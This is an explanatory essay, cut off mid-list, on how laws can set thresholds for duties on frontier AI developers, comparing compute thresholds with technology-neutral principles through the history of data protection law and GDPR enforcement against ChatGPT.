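# Legal duties for advanced AI that stay tied to model capability as the technology changes

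## What a legal threshold for AI does and why it goes out of date

A legal threshold for artificial intelligence (AI) is the test in a law that decides whether an AI model or its developer has a duty under that law. Thresholds matter most for laws on general-purpose AI models, which the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These include the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the EU and three US states have statutes on the most capable of these models. The drafters were concerned about rare but very large harms, such as AI help with a biological weapon. American texts call this catastrophic risk and define it by mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, while the EU calls it systemic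 risk. In the EU, the developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

Nobody can enforce or obey duties like these without a way to tell which models they cover. Bullock and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, note that "frontier model" has no self-evident meaning, so a law that used the phrase without defining it would leave some companies complying needlessly and others breaking the law by accident. A legislature could avoid the problem by covering every model, but then a university laboratory would file the same paperwork as a company with a billion-dollar budget. The Institute for Law & AI, in its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), defends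 thresholds because they help keep a policy proportionate and narrow. Even critics of particular thresholds tend to want a clear line somewhere. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticize the number most laws use, yet they reject a multi-part qualitative test because they think the uncertainty would discourage innovation.

### Compute, capability and proxies

How dangerous an AI model is depends partly on its capabilities, meaning what it can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in software or guiding a novice through a risky laboratory procedure. A capability evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, of these abilities. Like a driving examiner, the evaluator sets tasks under controlled conditions and has to infer from the results how the model will perform in real use.

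Training compute instead measures the amount of arithmetic that went into making the model. A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through computers, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time. One addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places, such as 2.5 × 1.2, is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations over the training process. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the distance a car has travelled rather than the car's speed. A slow chip that runs for a year can do as much arithmetic as a fast one that runs for a week. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed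 of 312 trillion operations a second. A thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's law.

A count of operations is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. Proxies are common in ordinary law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Winter and Bullock, 2024) uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, a "Speed Limit 55" sign whose purpose is safe driving. Some people drive safely above 55 miles per hour and some drive dangerously below it, but drivers can follow the number and police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

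Training compute is an indirect measure of risk. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage if it is misused or malfunctions, so Bullock and colleagues call compute "a proxy for a proxy". Regulators in some older industries limit the risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider this kind of limit ideal in theory, but they judge estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle decisions. The law therefore has to rely on proxies for now.

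A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Koessler and colleagues see a small sign of this in the official wording. In 2023 the UK government defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models", but the version used at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea dropped the word "today's". American statutes instead define the term by training compute, which gives companies a number to check but ties a changing category to a fixed threshold.

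### Two jobs for a threshold

A legal threshold can determine which developers have to notify a regulator and run tests. It can also determine which safeguards a model needs once the test results are in, such as tighter security or a delayed release. Medicine separates these tasks too. A screening test has to be cheap and early, and many healthy people take it. A positive result leads only to a closer examination, which determines the treatment.

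Heim and Koessler would use compute only to screen models. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training begins, whereas capability tests generally have to wait until the model is trained. They consider compute too crude for choosing safeguards. Koessler and colleagues would base that choice mainly on capability thresholds, which depend on what the model can do in tests. The one exception Heim and Koessler allow is that a law may require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

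A threshold's consequences affect how accurate it needs to be. If crossing it only triggers a notification and a round of tests, lawmakers can set it low and catch some harmless models. The same threshold is much harder to defend if crossing it automatically triggers expensive safeguards.

### Two errors, and how one line comes to make both

Any legal threshold based on a proxy will misclassify some cases. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and underinclusive when it misses cases its purpose should reach. Winter and Bullock give an example of each from technology law. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but it defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and start again. In 1992 Congress required royalties on digital recording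 equipment, but it wrote the rules around digital audio tape, which never became a household format, and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover an early MP3 player, which copied its music from a hard drive.

When a legal threshold covers a harmless AI model by mistake, the developer has to pay for risk plans, audits and reports, which Maldonado calls "a compliance tax". Dangerous models that the threshold misses go without the scrutiny the law exists to provide. Companies notice the compliance cost every year, but the danger from missed models may stay invisible until there is an accident, so there is probably more lobbying against thresholds that are too low than against those that are too high.

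A compute threshold that is accurate when a law passes can later cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Suppose a legislature finds a number of FLOP such that every model trained with more is dangerous and every model trained with less is harmless. Developers then discover training methods that yield more capability from each unit of compute, so dangerous models begin to appear below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips become cheaper, and smaller organisations with ordinary projects can afford to exceed it. Winter and Bullock cite an example that reflects both trends. The cost of training a simple program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They conclude that any compute threshold will probably become overinclusive and underinclusive soon after it takes effect.

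The underinclusive half of that argument is straightforward, but the overinclusive half needs another step. A model that crosses the old threshold with newer methods should, if anything, be more capable than the models the legislature had in mind, so there must be some other reason to exempt it. Experience may have shown that models of that size pose little risk, or society may have built up defences; Heim and Koessler give both as reasons to raise a threshold. Or lawmakers may have wanted to watch only the few models that go beyond what anyone has studied, in which case a leading model of three years ago no longer qualifies. Whether an old threshold is now too low or too high therefore depends on its purpose, which can't be determined from the number alone.

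The US government repeatedly had to raise the threshold in its export controls on supercomputers, which were meant to keep the machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. In 1991, as Winter and Bullock recount, officials defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed that figure, and the Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original. A worse problem was that engineers had by then learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a buyer could exceed any limit with machines that each fell below it. The government kept using theoretical operations per second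 as its measure until 2006.

The rule failed in two different ways. While ordinary computers were only getting faster, raising the number fixed the rule, at least for a year or two. Once clusters arrived, no number would have worked, because the speed of a single machine no longer had much to do with what a foreign government could compute. A compute threshold for AI can fail in either way. However, Winter and Bullock chose their cases as illustrations and did not count how often technology rules hold up, so the history supports a warning better than a forecast.

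### Slow rules and fast rules

Technology often advances faster than law can adapt, as Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality*. Scholars of regulation call this the pacing problem. How much harm an outdated threshold does depends largely on who can change it, and lawmakers can choose the level of law at which to set it.

The statute is the slowest level to change, because a bill and every later amendment must get through committees, votes and possible vetoes. But elected representatives have then settled who has the duty, and courts have fewer grounds to overturn it.

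The next option is binding rules that an executive body makes under a power in the statute. In the United States these are agency regulations. The closest EU equivalent for this purpose is the delegated act, by which the Commission changes specified parts of a law unless the Parliament or the Council of member-state governments objects. Agencies know their subject better than legislators do and can act sooner, but the process can still be slow. An American agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer them and issue a final text. This takes from several months to several years, according to Bullock and colleagues, and White House review of major rules typically adds months. The public loses some control because unelected officials decide the law's scope, and companies lose some certainty because a court can strike the rule down. A later administration can also undo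 what an earlier one put in place. President Biden put a compute threshold into an executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Technical standards and codes of practice come below that. Specialists write them, often with people from the companies concerned, and can in principle revise them without a legislature. They are usually voluntary but can carry legal weight. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Democratic control is weaker because the people who decide the details are not accountable to voters and may work for the companies the rules apply to.

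Guidance is the fastest level. It is a regulator's published reading of the law, not a law, so a US agency can issue it without the full rule-making procedure. For the same reason, it gives the least certainty, since a court can disagree with it and the regulator can withdraw it.

Lawmakers often combine the levels by putting a broad definition in the statute and the technical detail in rules that are quicker to change. The supercomputer case suggests a limit to this approach. If a statute lets an agency adjust only the number of FLOP, the agency can do little once FLOP are no longer the right measure.

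### The AI Act's three years in draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its officials had prepared the text around 2019 and 2020, when general-purpose models were still niche. According to *A law for foundation models*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, the proposal did not explicitly cover these models. It regulated applications of AI but not the underlying models. Reuters reported in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* (2023) that the word "chatbot" appeared once in the proposal's 108 pages.

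OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter's *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024). The law was not caught wholly unprepared, because the negotiating position that the Council adopted on 6 December already gave providers of general-purpose systems some obligations. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, stresses this point. The larger change came from the Parliament. Generative AI still had no prominent place in lawmakers' plans in February 2023, but by mid-April members were racing to rewrite the text, and on 14 June they adopted a position with a separate, tiered set of duties for the models themselves.

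The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the EU AI Act on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2024), and the Council on 21 May. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*), and its duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk took effect a year later.

The EU's AI Act took 37 months to go from proposal to the Council's final vote. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which compounds to roughly seventyfold over the same period. The EU was able to add rules for a technology that its first draft had left out because the bill was still open. If the act had passed in the summer of 2022, the same change would have needed a new proposal and another round of negotiation.

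### Four designs

Lawmakers and scholars have developed four main ways to write a threshold that might survive this kind of change. A technology-neutral rule, the method used in data protection law, states an aim or principle without naming a technique and leaves regulators to fill in the details through guidance. A compute threshold applies the duty to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A capability threshold applies it based on what tests show a model can do. A developer-size threshold applies it to companies above a certain size. Scholars writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) prefer this last approach to rules aimed at individual models, and American law already uses it in finance and insurance.

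## The case for technology-neutral principles: data protection law from 1970 to the GDPR

Data protection law governs what public bodies and companies may do with information about identifiable people. European legislators began in 1970 with rules written around the computers of the time, which filled a room and which few organisations owned. Smaller, cheaper computers made those rules unworkable. From 1980 legislators moved to general principles, which survive with modest changes in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. This history is the strongest evidence for writing AI developers' duties as general principles too.

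### Laws built around computer centres

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act on 7 October 1970, while its civil service was moving paperwork onto computers in a few public computing centres. The act created an independent commissioner, whose first annual report, *Erster Tätigkeitsbericht* (Hessischer Datenschutzbeauftragter, 1972), describes the worry behind the law. Separate offices kept each resident's basic details in well over 100 card indexes, and planners wanted to store them once, in a system that any authorised office could consult. The separate indexes were wasteful, but they had also prevented any one official from seeing a full picture of a person's life.

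The drafters described the technology closely. Section 1 applied only to the state's public bodies, and there only to documents prepared for machine data processing, the stored data and the results. An ordinary paper index fell outside it. Section 6 named the state's computing centre and the municipal ones among the bodies that had to answer parliament's requests for information. According to the commissioner, parliament and government knew that no act written then could go unchanged for many years, and they preferred an incomplete law in 1970 to a perfect one that came too late.

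Sweden's *Data Act* (1973) went further, because it also covered private companies. A company or agency needed permission from the new Data Inspection Board before keeping a "personal file", meaning any list or notes about individuals held by automatic data processing. The Board had to consider whether the file threatened "undue encroachment" upon the privacy of the people in it. It could set conditions on the data, the technical equipment and the length of storage. Anyone who kept a file without permission risked a fine or up to a year in prison.

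Licensing was a reasonable choice at the time. As Spiecker gen. Döhmann explains in *The More the Merrier*, early legislators placed data processing in the tradition of technology law, alongside atomic energy and chemicals, where the state controls a danger at its source. Very few organisations needed data processing or had the money for it, so a regulator could hope to look at each one. Frontier AI is similar now, with few leading developers and very large computing centres, which is part of the appeal of a threshold based on hardware use.

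### What small computers did to the licence

A regulator can license every file only while there are few of them. Under the version of Sweden's law in force from 1989, most file keepers needed only a general licence, but they still needed specific permission for files on matters such as health, criminal convictions or political views, and for files on people with whom they had no existing relationship. Jacob Palme's *Swedish Attempts to Regulate the Internet* explains that Sweden gave up advance permission because it took too long once computers were in wide use, though this slightly overstates how far Sweden gave it up.

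The definition of a file caused as much trouble as the licence. Palme, a critic of the act, points out that the act covered any mention of a person in any text on a computer, which formally made almost all use of the internet illegal. By 1978 the act had already led to a ban on one of Sweden's first electronic bulletin boards, where users posted messages for one another.

In December 1997 the Swedish government proposed replacing the existing act in *Prop. 1997/98:44*. It said that technical change, among other things, had left the act out of date in both content and drafting, and noted that nobody had defended it during the legislative process. The new *Personal Data Act* (1998) opens with its purpose, protecting people's personal integrity, whereas the old act opened with a definition of a file.

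The parts of the old act that did not depend on licences lasted much better. By 1989 it also required file keepers to hold each file for a specific purpose, to record nothing outside that purpose, and to protect the data against loss and unlawful disclosure. All of these duties are now in the GDPR. Because these principles survived while the technology-specific provisions of the same statute failed, the act is stronger evidence for technology-neutral principles than a comparison between laws from different countries.

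Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's late-1990s essay *Generational Development of Data Protection in Europe* places these changes in a wider pattern. The laws of the early 1970s, including those of Hesse and Sweden, tried to control the technology itself. They referred to data banks and files and relied on procedures suited to a few large installations. Those procedures broke down when small computers spread processing across thousands of organisations. In the late 1970s, legislators in France, Austria, Denmark and Norway turned towards rights that individuals could exercise themselves. The German Constitutional Court went further in its 1983 judgment on the national census, which recognised each person's right to decide how others use their data. Later legislators recognised that individuals usually bargain from a weak position, so they barred people from waiving some protections and added special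 rules for particular sectors.

The shift from specific rules to general ones was uneven, since special rules came back at the end, and much of the change concerned the role of the individual more than the design of computers. But the vocabulary of the laws did move in one direction, away from "registers". In a list of European statutes from CIPIL, a law centre at the University of Cambridge, Denmark's laws of 1978 are a *Private Registers Act* and a *Public Authorities' Registers Act*, and Norway's law of the same year is an *Act relating to Personal Data Registers*. In 2000 Denmark adopted an *Act on Processing of Personal Data* and Norway a *Personal Data Act*.

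### The turn to principles

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted guidelines on privacy. They contain eight principles: limits on collection, data quality, stated purposes, limits on use, security, openness, individual access and accountability. The guidelines are not binding, but their drafters defined the scope in a new way. They apply to personal data that endanger privacy and individual liberties because of how the data are processed, what kind of data they are, or the context of use, whether or not a computer is involved. The OECD countries revised the guidelines in 2013 but kept the eight principles unchanged.

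In 1981 the Council of Europe, a body of European states separate from the EU, put similar principles into a binding treaty, Convention 108. States that joined had to ensure that organisations obtained data fairly, held them for specified purposes, kept them accurate and deleted identifying details when they no longer needed them. The treaty still applied to "automated" files. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 (95/46), which set out what member states' national laws had to achieve, also covered structured paper files. According to its preamble, protection should not depend on the techniques used, because people could then circumvent it.

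The directive kept one part of the Swedish approach by requiring organisations to notify a regulator of their automated processing, with some exceptions. The GDPR abolished that duty, and its preamble explains that notification cost money without always improving protection. Regulators were to concentrate instead on the kinds of processing most likely to cause serious harm.

The principles of data protection law hardly changed between the early 1970s and the GDPR. Yeung and Bygrave (2021), in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime*, trace the GDPR's core provisions to the "fair information practice principles" of the mainframe era. Most European lawmakers thought these had held up well and needed only small adjustments, such as an explicit duty to demonstrate compliance. Yeung and Bygrave conclude that the regulation has a good deal of "future-proofing" built in.

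Hesse provides a rough measure of how long such laws last. HBDI's *Hessisches Datenschutz- und Informationsfreiheitsgesetz* (2023), a guide by the state's present commissioner, recounts five acts, from 1970, 1978, 1986, 1998 and 2018. The second already extended the law from automated processing to any processing in files. The gaps between the acts are about 7, 9, 12 and 19 years, which fits the view that general wording lasts longer. This is weak evidence, though, because Hesse mostly acted after the federal parliament (1977), the Constitutional Court (1983) or the EU (1995 and 2016) had done so.

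### How the GDPR keeps up without amendment

The GDPR sets out its aim of technology neutrality in Recital 15. Recitals are the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, which guide interpretation but do not create duties on their own. Recital 15 states that protection "should not depend on the techniques used", because otherwise there would be a serious risk of circumvention (GDPR.eu, *Recital 15 Technology neutrality*). People had used clusters of ordinary computers to get around the American supercomputer controls in this way.

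The articles carry this out in several ways. Article 5 sets out general principles that apply to nearly all processing of personal data. Under purpose limitation, for example, an organisation must collect data for a specified purpose and may not later use them in a way incompatible with it. Suppose a furniture shop takes a customer's address to deliver a sofa and later wants to sell the address to a credit-scoring company. The legal question is the same whether the shop keeps the address on a card, in a 1990s database or in the training data of a machine-learning system.

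Articles 25 and 32 deal with safeguards, which go out of date faster than principles. Article 32 requires organisations to keep data secure, and Article 25 requires them to build data protection into their systems when designing and running them. Neither sets a fixed technical standard. Organisations must adopt appropriate measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people.

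What counts as "state of the art" changes over time. Many websites once protected passwords with a scrambling method called MD5, which attackers can now defeat easily. A company that still relied on it would probably fall short of Article 32, although the article's text has not changed. Article 32 mentions encryption only as an example of a measure that may be appropriate. Yeung and Bygrave describe the article as a fairly concrete outcome standard, which sets the result and leaves the method open. Judging whether an organisation has met such a standard takes expertise. They think Europe's regulators can do this because the data protection and cybersecurity agencies employ the necessary experts and share what they know.

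Article 35 is the closest thing in the GDPR to the kind of threshold AI laws need. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it starts any type of processing that is likely to result in a "high risk" to people's rights and freedoms, "in particular using new technologies". The organisation must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. If the risk would remain high without further measures, it must consult the regulator before going ahead. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes.

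That test does not refer to any particular machine, technique or quantity of computing, and the technologies that count as "new" change over time. The article gives three examples of processing that needs an assessment: automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions, large-scale use of sensitive data, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National regulators must also publish lists of such processing, which they can extend without new legislation. A company that skips a required assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

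The case for principles rests largely on matching duties to risk. The GDPR covers almost everyone who processes personal data outside purely private life, and its duties vary with the risk, so its drafters never had to draw a line between dangerous organisations and harmless ones. An AI law built the same way would have no FLOP threshold to raise or lower. Regulators have already applied the GDPR to chatbots that did not exist when the EU adopted it, although this does not show that they did so quickly or consistently.

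### The cookie rule

Another EU privacy law shows what can happen when a duty depends on a technical operation. A directive on privacy in telecommunications singled out ISDN, a digital telephone standard of the period. The EU adopted the directive in December 1997 and replaced it in July 2002, less than five years later, according to *Two decades of personal data protection* (2024), a commemorative book from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS).

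Its successor, the ePrivacy Directive, contains the rule behind the consent banners on European websites. Article 5(3) applies when somebody stores information on a user's device or reads information already there. In practice, it mainly governs cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning browser. The 2002 version required websites to inform users and let them refuse. Since an amendment in 2009, websites have needed consent first, unless the operation is necessary to transmit a message or provide a service the user has requested.

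The article's duty depends on where a company stores or reads information, whatever the information reveals, so the article is not technology-neutral even though it never uses the word "cookie". As worded, it requires consent for a cookie that only counts visits. Yet a shop can build a detailed profile from customers' account purchases and keep it on its own computers without needing consent under this rule, and only the GDPR limits that profile. The rule therefore covers both too much and too little. Some of the directive's other duties had a similar gap. They bound telephone companies but not internet messaging services such as WhatsApp until December 2020, when a change to definitions in a separate telecommunications law brought those services in.

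In January 2017 the European Commission proposed a regulation to replace the directive and wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. The Parliament settled its position in October 2017, but the member states did not agree on theirs until February 2021, and the negotiations then stalled. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement and considered the text outdated. In November 2025 it proposed to move much of the cookie rule into the GDPR instead.

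So the update went out of date before anyone could adopt it. Technology was one cause, but the institutions also disagreed about online advertising and about how far states could order companies to retain communications records. A general law on the same subject would have met the same opponents, but it would need amending less often, and every amendment reopens the political argument.

### Vague words and hidden assumptions

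Legal scholars have criticised technology neutrality for about as long as legislators have endorsed it. Bert-Jaap Koops, in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), finds that people use the phrase with different aims. Some want the law to treat online and offline conduct alike, some want it to avoid favouring one product over another, and some want it to last. Laws written to last tend to be worded more abstractly, which makes it harder for people to know in advance what the law requires. Chris Reed, in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), also distinguishes several meanings of the term and treats neutrality as a choice that legislators have to justify case by case.

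Yeung and Bygrave show the drawbacks of vagueness in the GDPR. They draw on the legal scholar Colin Diver, who held that a good rule is clear, easy to apply and true to its purpose, and that drafters have to trade these qualities against one another. A detailed rule is clear but can miss its purpose, and companies can follow its letter while defeating its aim. A broad principle fits the purpose but leaves people unsure what to do. Small firms then have to pay for legal advice, a cost that large firms absorb easily. Large technology companies can also litigate over what the words mean, so broad wording meant to protect individuals may end up helping the most powerful firms.

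Yeung and Bygrave also explain that broad wording works when regulators and companies share an understanding of what a general term requires, as they can in a close-knit industry such as nuclear power. The organisations covered by the GDPR, from corner shops to governments, have no such shared understanding. A law on frontier AI would apply to far fewer organisations, which makes the nuclear comparison more apt. But nuclear engineers have had decades to agree on what safe practice is, while AI developers still disagree about much of it.

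The other main objection is that neutral wording can still assume the technology of its day. Kelleher (2015), in *EU Data Protection Law*, notes that the first proposal for the 1995 directive, published on 5 November 1990, rested on concepts such as mainframes and desktop PCs in centralised, carefully managed systems. Tim Berners-Lee circulated his proposal for the World Wide Web a week later. Seipel (1996), in *Comments on the EC Data Protection Directive*, found "register thinking" in the final text too. The directive required organisations to inform people when they obtained data about them from somebody else, which is manageable for a credit register but absurd for everyone who receives a list of email addresses. Seipel also asked how a right to erasure could work for a digital photograph when one person in it wants to be removed and another wants to stay. In 2007 Sweden exempted ordinary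 running text from most of its detailed data protection rules, as long as nobody used it to violate a person's integrity.

The central term "personal data" has the same weakness. *What Amendments Need to Be Made to the Current EU Legal Framework* (Papadaki, 2018) identifies several technological assumptions in the term, including that anonymisation is robust. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that a postcode, sex and date of birth are enough to single out 87% of Americans, so a data set without names may still identify most people in it. Purpose limitation works best when an organisation knows why it wants data before collecting them, but large-scale data analysis often finds the uses afterwards. *Regime Change?* (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, 2016) finds that the GDPR tightens the rules on collecting data for such analysis but gives a mixed picture on purposes and storage.

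Defenders of general principles have a good answer to the charge of vagueness, much of it from Koops. Lower-level rules can supply the detail that an abstract statute leaves out, as the regulators' lists under Article 35 of the GDPR do. This answer depends on the regulator, because until somebody writes the detail, companies have only the abstract rule.

They can also answer the point about hidden assumptions, since drafters can remove some of them. The GDPR's preamble says that whether a person is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used, given the technology available at the time, so a data set can become personal data as methods improve. A mistaken assumption also tends to do less damage in a principle than in a trigger. Seipel's photograph is a hard case for the right to erasure, but the right still works for most records, whereas the Swedish licence failed for nearly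 every file in the country.

Paul Ohm's *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) argues that legislatures have to reconsider a law tied to one technology when that technology changes, while a neutral law automatically covers inventions that no elected representative has debated. Ohm thinks this automatic extension is dangerous when the law gives powers to the police, and better drafting does not prevent it. The objection is weaker where the law protects people from the powerful, as data protection law does. The GDPR also requires the Commission to review it every four years, though a review does not oblige anyone to act.

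Remaining in force is also only a limited success for a legal principle. Spiecker gen. Döhmann describes the GDPR as partly a reaction to the ineffectiveness of the earlier law and its weak and contradictory enforcement, even though the principles were much the same. A principle can last for decades partly because it seldom settles a question. The GDPR also lets a company judge first whether its processing is "high risk" and so needs an assessment. A regulator may discover a mistake only after people have complained. That is often soon enough to order a correction and impose a fine for a misused customer database, but a fine would be little help if a developer had wrongly concluded that its frontier model could not assist a biological attack.

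## How guidance and courts applied the GDPR to new technology, and how long it took

National regulators are the first to interpret the GDPR's general principles, through guidance and orders to particular companies. The Court of Justice of the EU settles the meaning for everyone if a case reaches it. Italy's regulator applied the GDPR to ChatGPT four months after its release. The regulators' joint opinion on AI models came two years after the release, and after four years there is still no known ruling from the Court on how the GDPR applies to generative AI.

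### Guidance before the law applied

The EU adopted the GDPR on 27 April 2016, but it applied only from 25 May 2018, so organisations had two years to prepare. Regulators used that time to explain the law's vaguer terms through the Article 29 Working Party, a committee of national regulators named after the article of the 1995 directive that set it up. The Working Party would publish draft guidance, take comments for some weeks and then adopt a revised version.

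The Working Party's guidelines on impact assessments are a good example. The GDPR requires an assessment when processing is likely to pose a "high risk", a phrase that gives companies little to work with. The Working Party published draft guidelines in April 2017 and the final text on 4 October, less than 18 months after the GDPR was adopted. It made the threshold usable by listing nine warning signs, including sensitive data, large scale, systematic monitoring and innovative uses of technology, and advising that processing with two of them would usually need an assessment. For example, a motorway camera system that recognises number plates would need one, but an online magazine that emails a daily digest to its subscribers would not.

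Other guidelines came late. The final guidelines on automated decisions date from 6 February 2018 and those on consent from 10 April, about six weeks before the GDPR began to apply. Companies that started on their consent forms early had only a draft to work from, or no guidelines at all.

On 25 May 2018 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party. It has essentially the same members but can also settle disputes between national regulators with binding decisions. On its first day it endorsed 16 of the Working Party's guidelines, and it has since revised several while the GDPR's text stayed the same. In May 2020, for instance, it reissued the consent guidelines to make clear that scrolling down a web page does not count as consent.

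Guidelines are not binding, but the regulators who write them also investigate and fine companies, so a company that follows them runs little risk of a penalty. Judges treat them as expert opinion and sometimes agree with them. The Working Party read the GDPR's article on automated decisions as a ban that applies even if nobody objects, while some lawyers read it as a right that people had to invoke. The Court adopted the Working Party's reading in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. In the nearly six years between the guidelines and the ruling, nobody could definitively tell a lender that the other reading was wrong.

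The Court has also read data protection law more broadly than the guidance did. In 2008 the Working Party treated search engines mainly as intermediaries for the pages they list. In 2014, in *Google Spain*, the Court held that a search engine's operator is itself responsible for the personal data in its results and must remove some links on request. By then Google had been running its search engine for about 16 years.

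### The Italian case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people it was using their data, had no legal basis for collecting the data to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, then restored it at the end of April after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check.

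This is the best evidence for the principles model, because a regulator got changes to the fastest-growing product of its day within a month.

The Garante took about another 18 months to reach a final decision, which it made on 2 November 2024 and announced on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million because, in its view, the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not been open about it, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) calls it the first GDPR fine for generative AI. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how it trains its models.

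The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court found that Italy had no authority to judge OpenAI, and the judgment rested almost entirely on this procedural point, according to PPC Land. Under the GDPR, the regulator of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when Italy opened its case, but it set one up in Ireland during the investigation.

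Three years of proceedings ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe. That is slightly overstated, since the Garante also fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, but there are very few cases either way. The division of work between national regulators failed in Rome, and no wording of the principles would have prevented that.

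### The UK's consultation in chapters

Britain kept the GDPR almost word for word after leaving the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), faced the same questions. Between January and July 2024 it published five short chapters, each with a proposed reading of the law and a few weeks for comments. They covered, in order, the legal basis for training on data copied from the web, the purposes of training and use, the accuracy of outputs, people's rights over their data, and which company in the supply chain is responsible.

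The ICO published its conclusions in December 2024, after receiving just over 200 responses. It kept its position on three chapters and changed it on two. In January 2024 it had been ready to accept that developers generally need to copy data from the web on a large scale. Respondents pointed out that some developers license data from publishers, and the ICO then told developers to show why such alternatives would not work for them.

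The regulator published in chapters, so developers had its provisional view on the most urgent question, the legal basis, eleven months before its final view. A developer that relied on the provisional view would have had to change its paperwork, and perhaps more, at the end of the year.

### What the European Board decided about AI models

The Irish regulator, which oversees many of the large American technology companies, put the question to the Board on 4 September 2024. It explained that national regulators had no common position. Hamburg's regulator, for example, had argued in July that large language models store no personal data. Ireland also had a practical reason to ask, because Meta had paused its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened in June.

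The GDPR gives the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) eight weeks to answer a request for an opinion, or fourteen if the matter is complex. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) appeared on 17 December, 13 weeks after the file went out to members. But the GDPR sets no deadline for making a request, and ChatGPT had already been public for 21 months when this one was made.

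The Board first considered when a model is anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a company could run an anonymous model without most of the law's duties. The Board found that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers have shown that they can sometimes extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident. Both tests take into account all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. A model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice cannot count as anonymous. For other models, national regulators have to examine the developer's evidence case by case.

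The next issue was the legal basis for training. The GDPR allows an organisation to use personal data only on one of six grounds. Consent is one of them, but a developer that copies billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned in them. Most developers therefore rely on "legitimate interest", which has three steps:

1. The developer needs a lawful, clearly described and real interest. The Board accepted that building a chatbot to assist users can be one.
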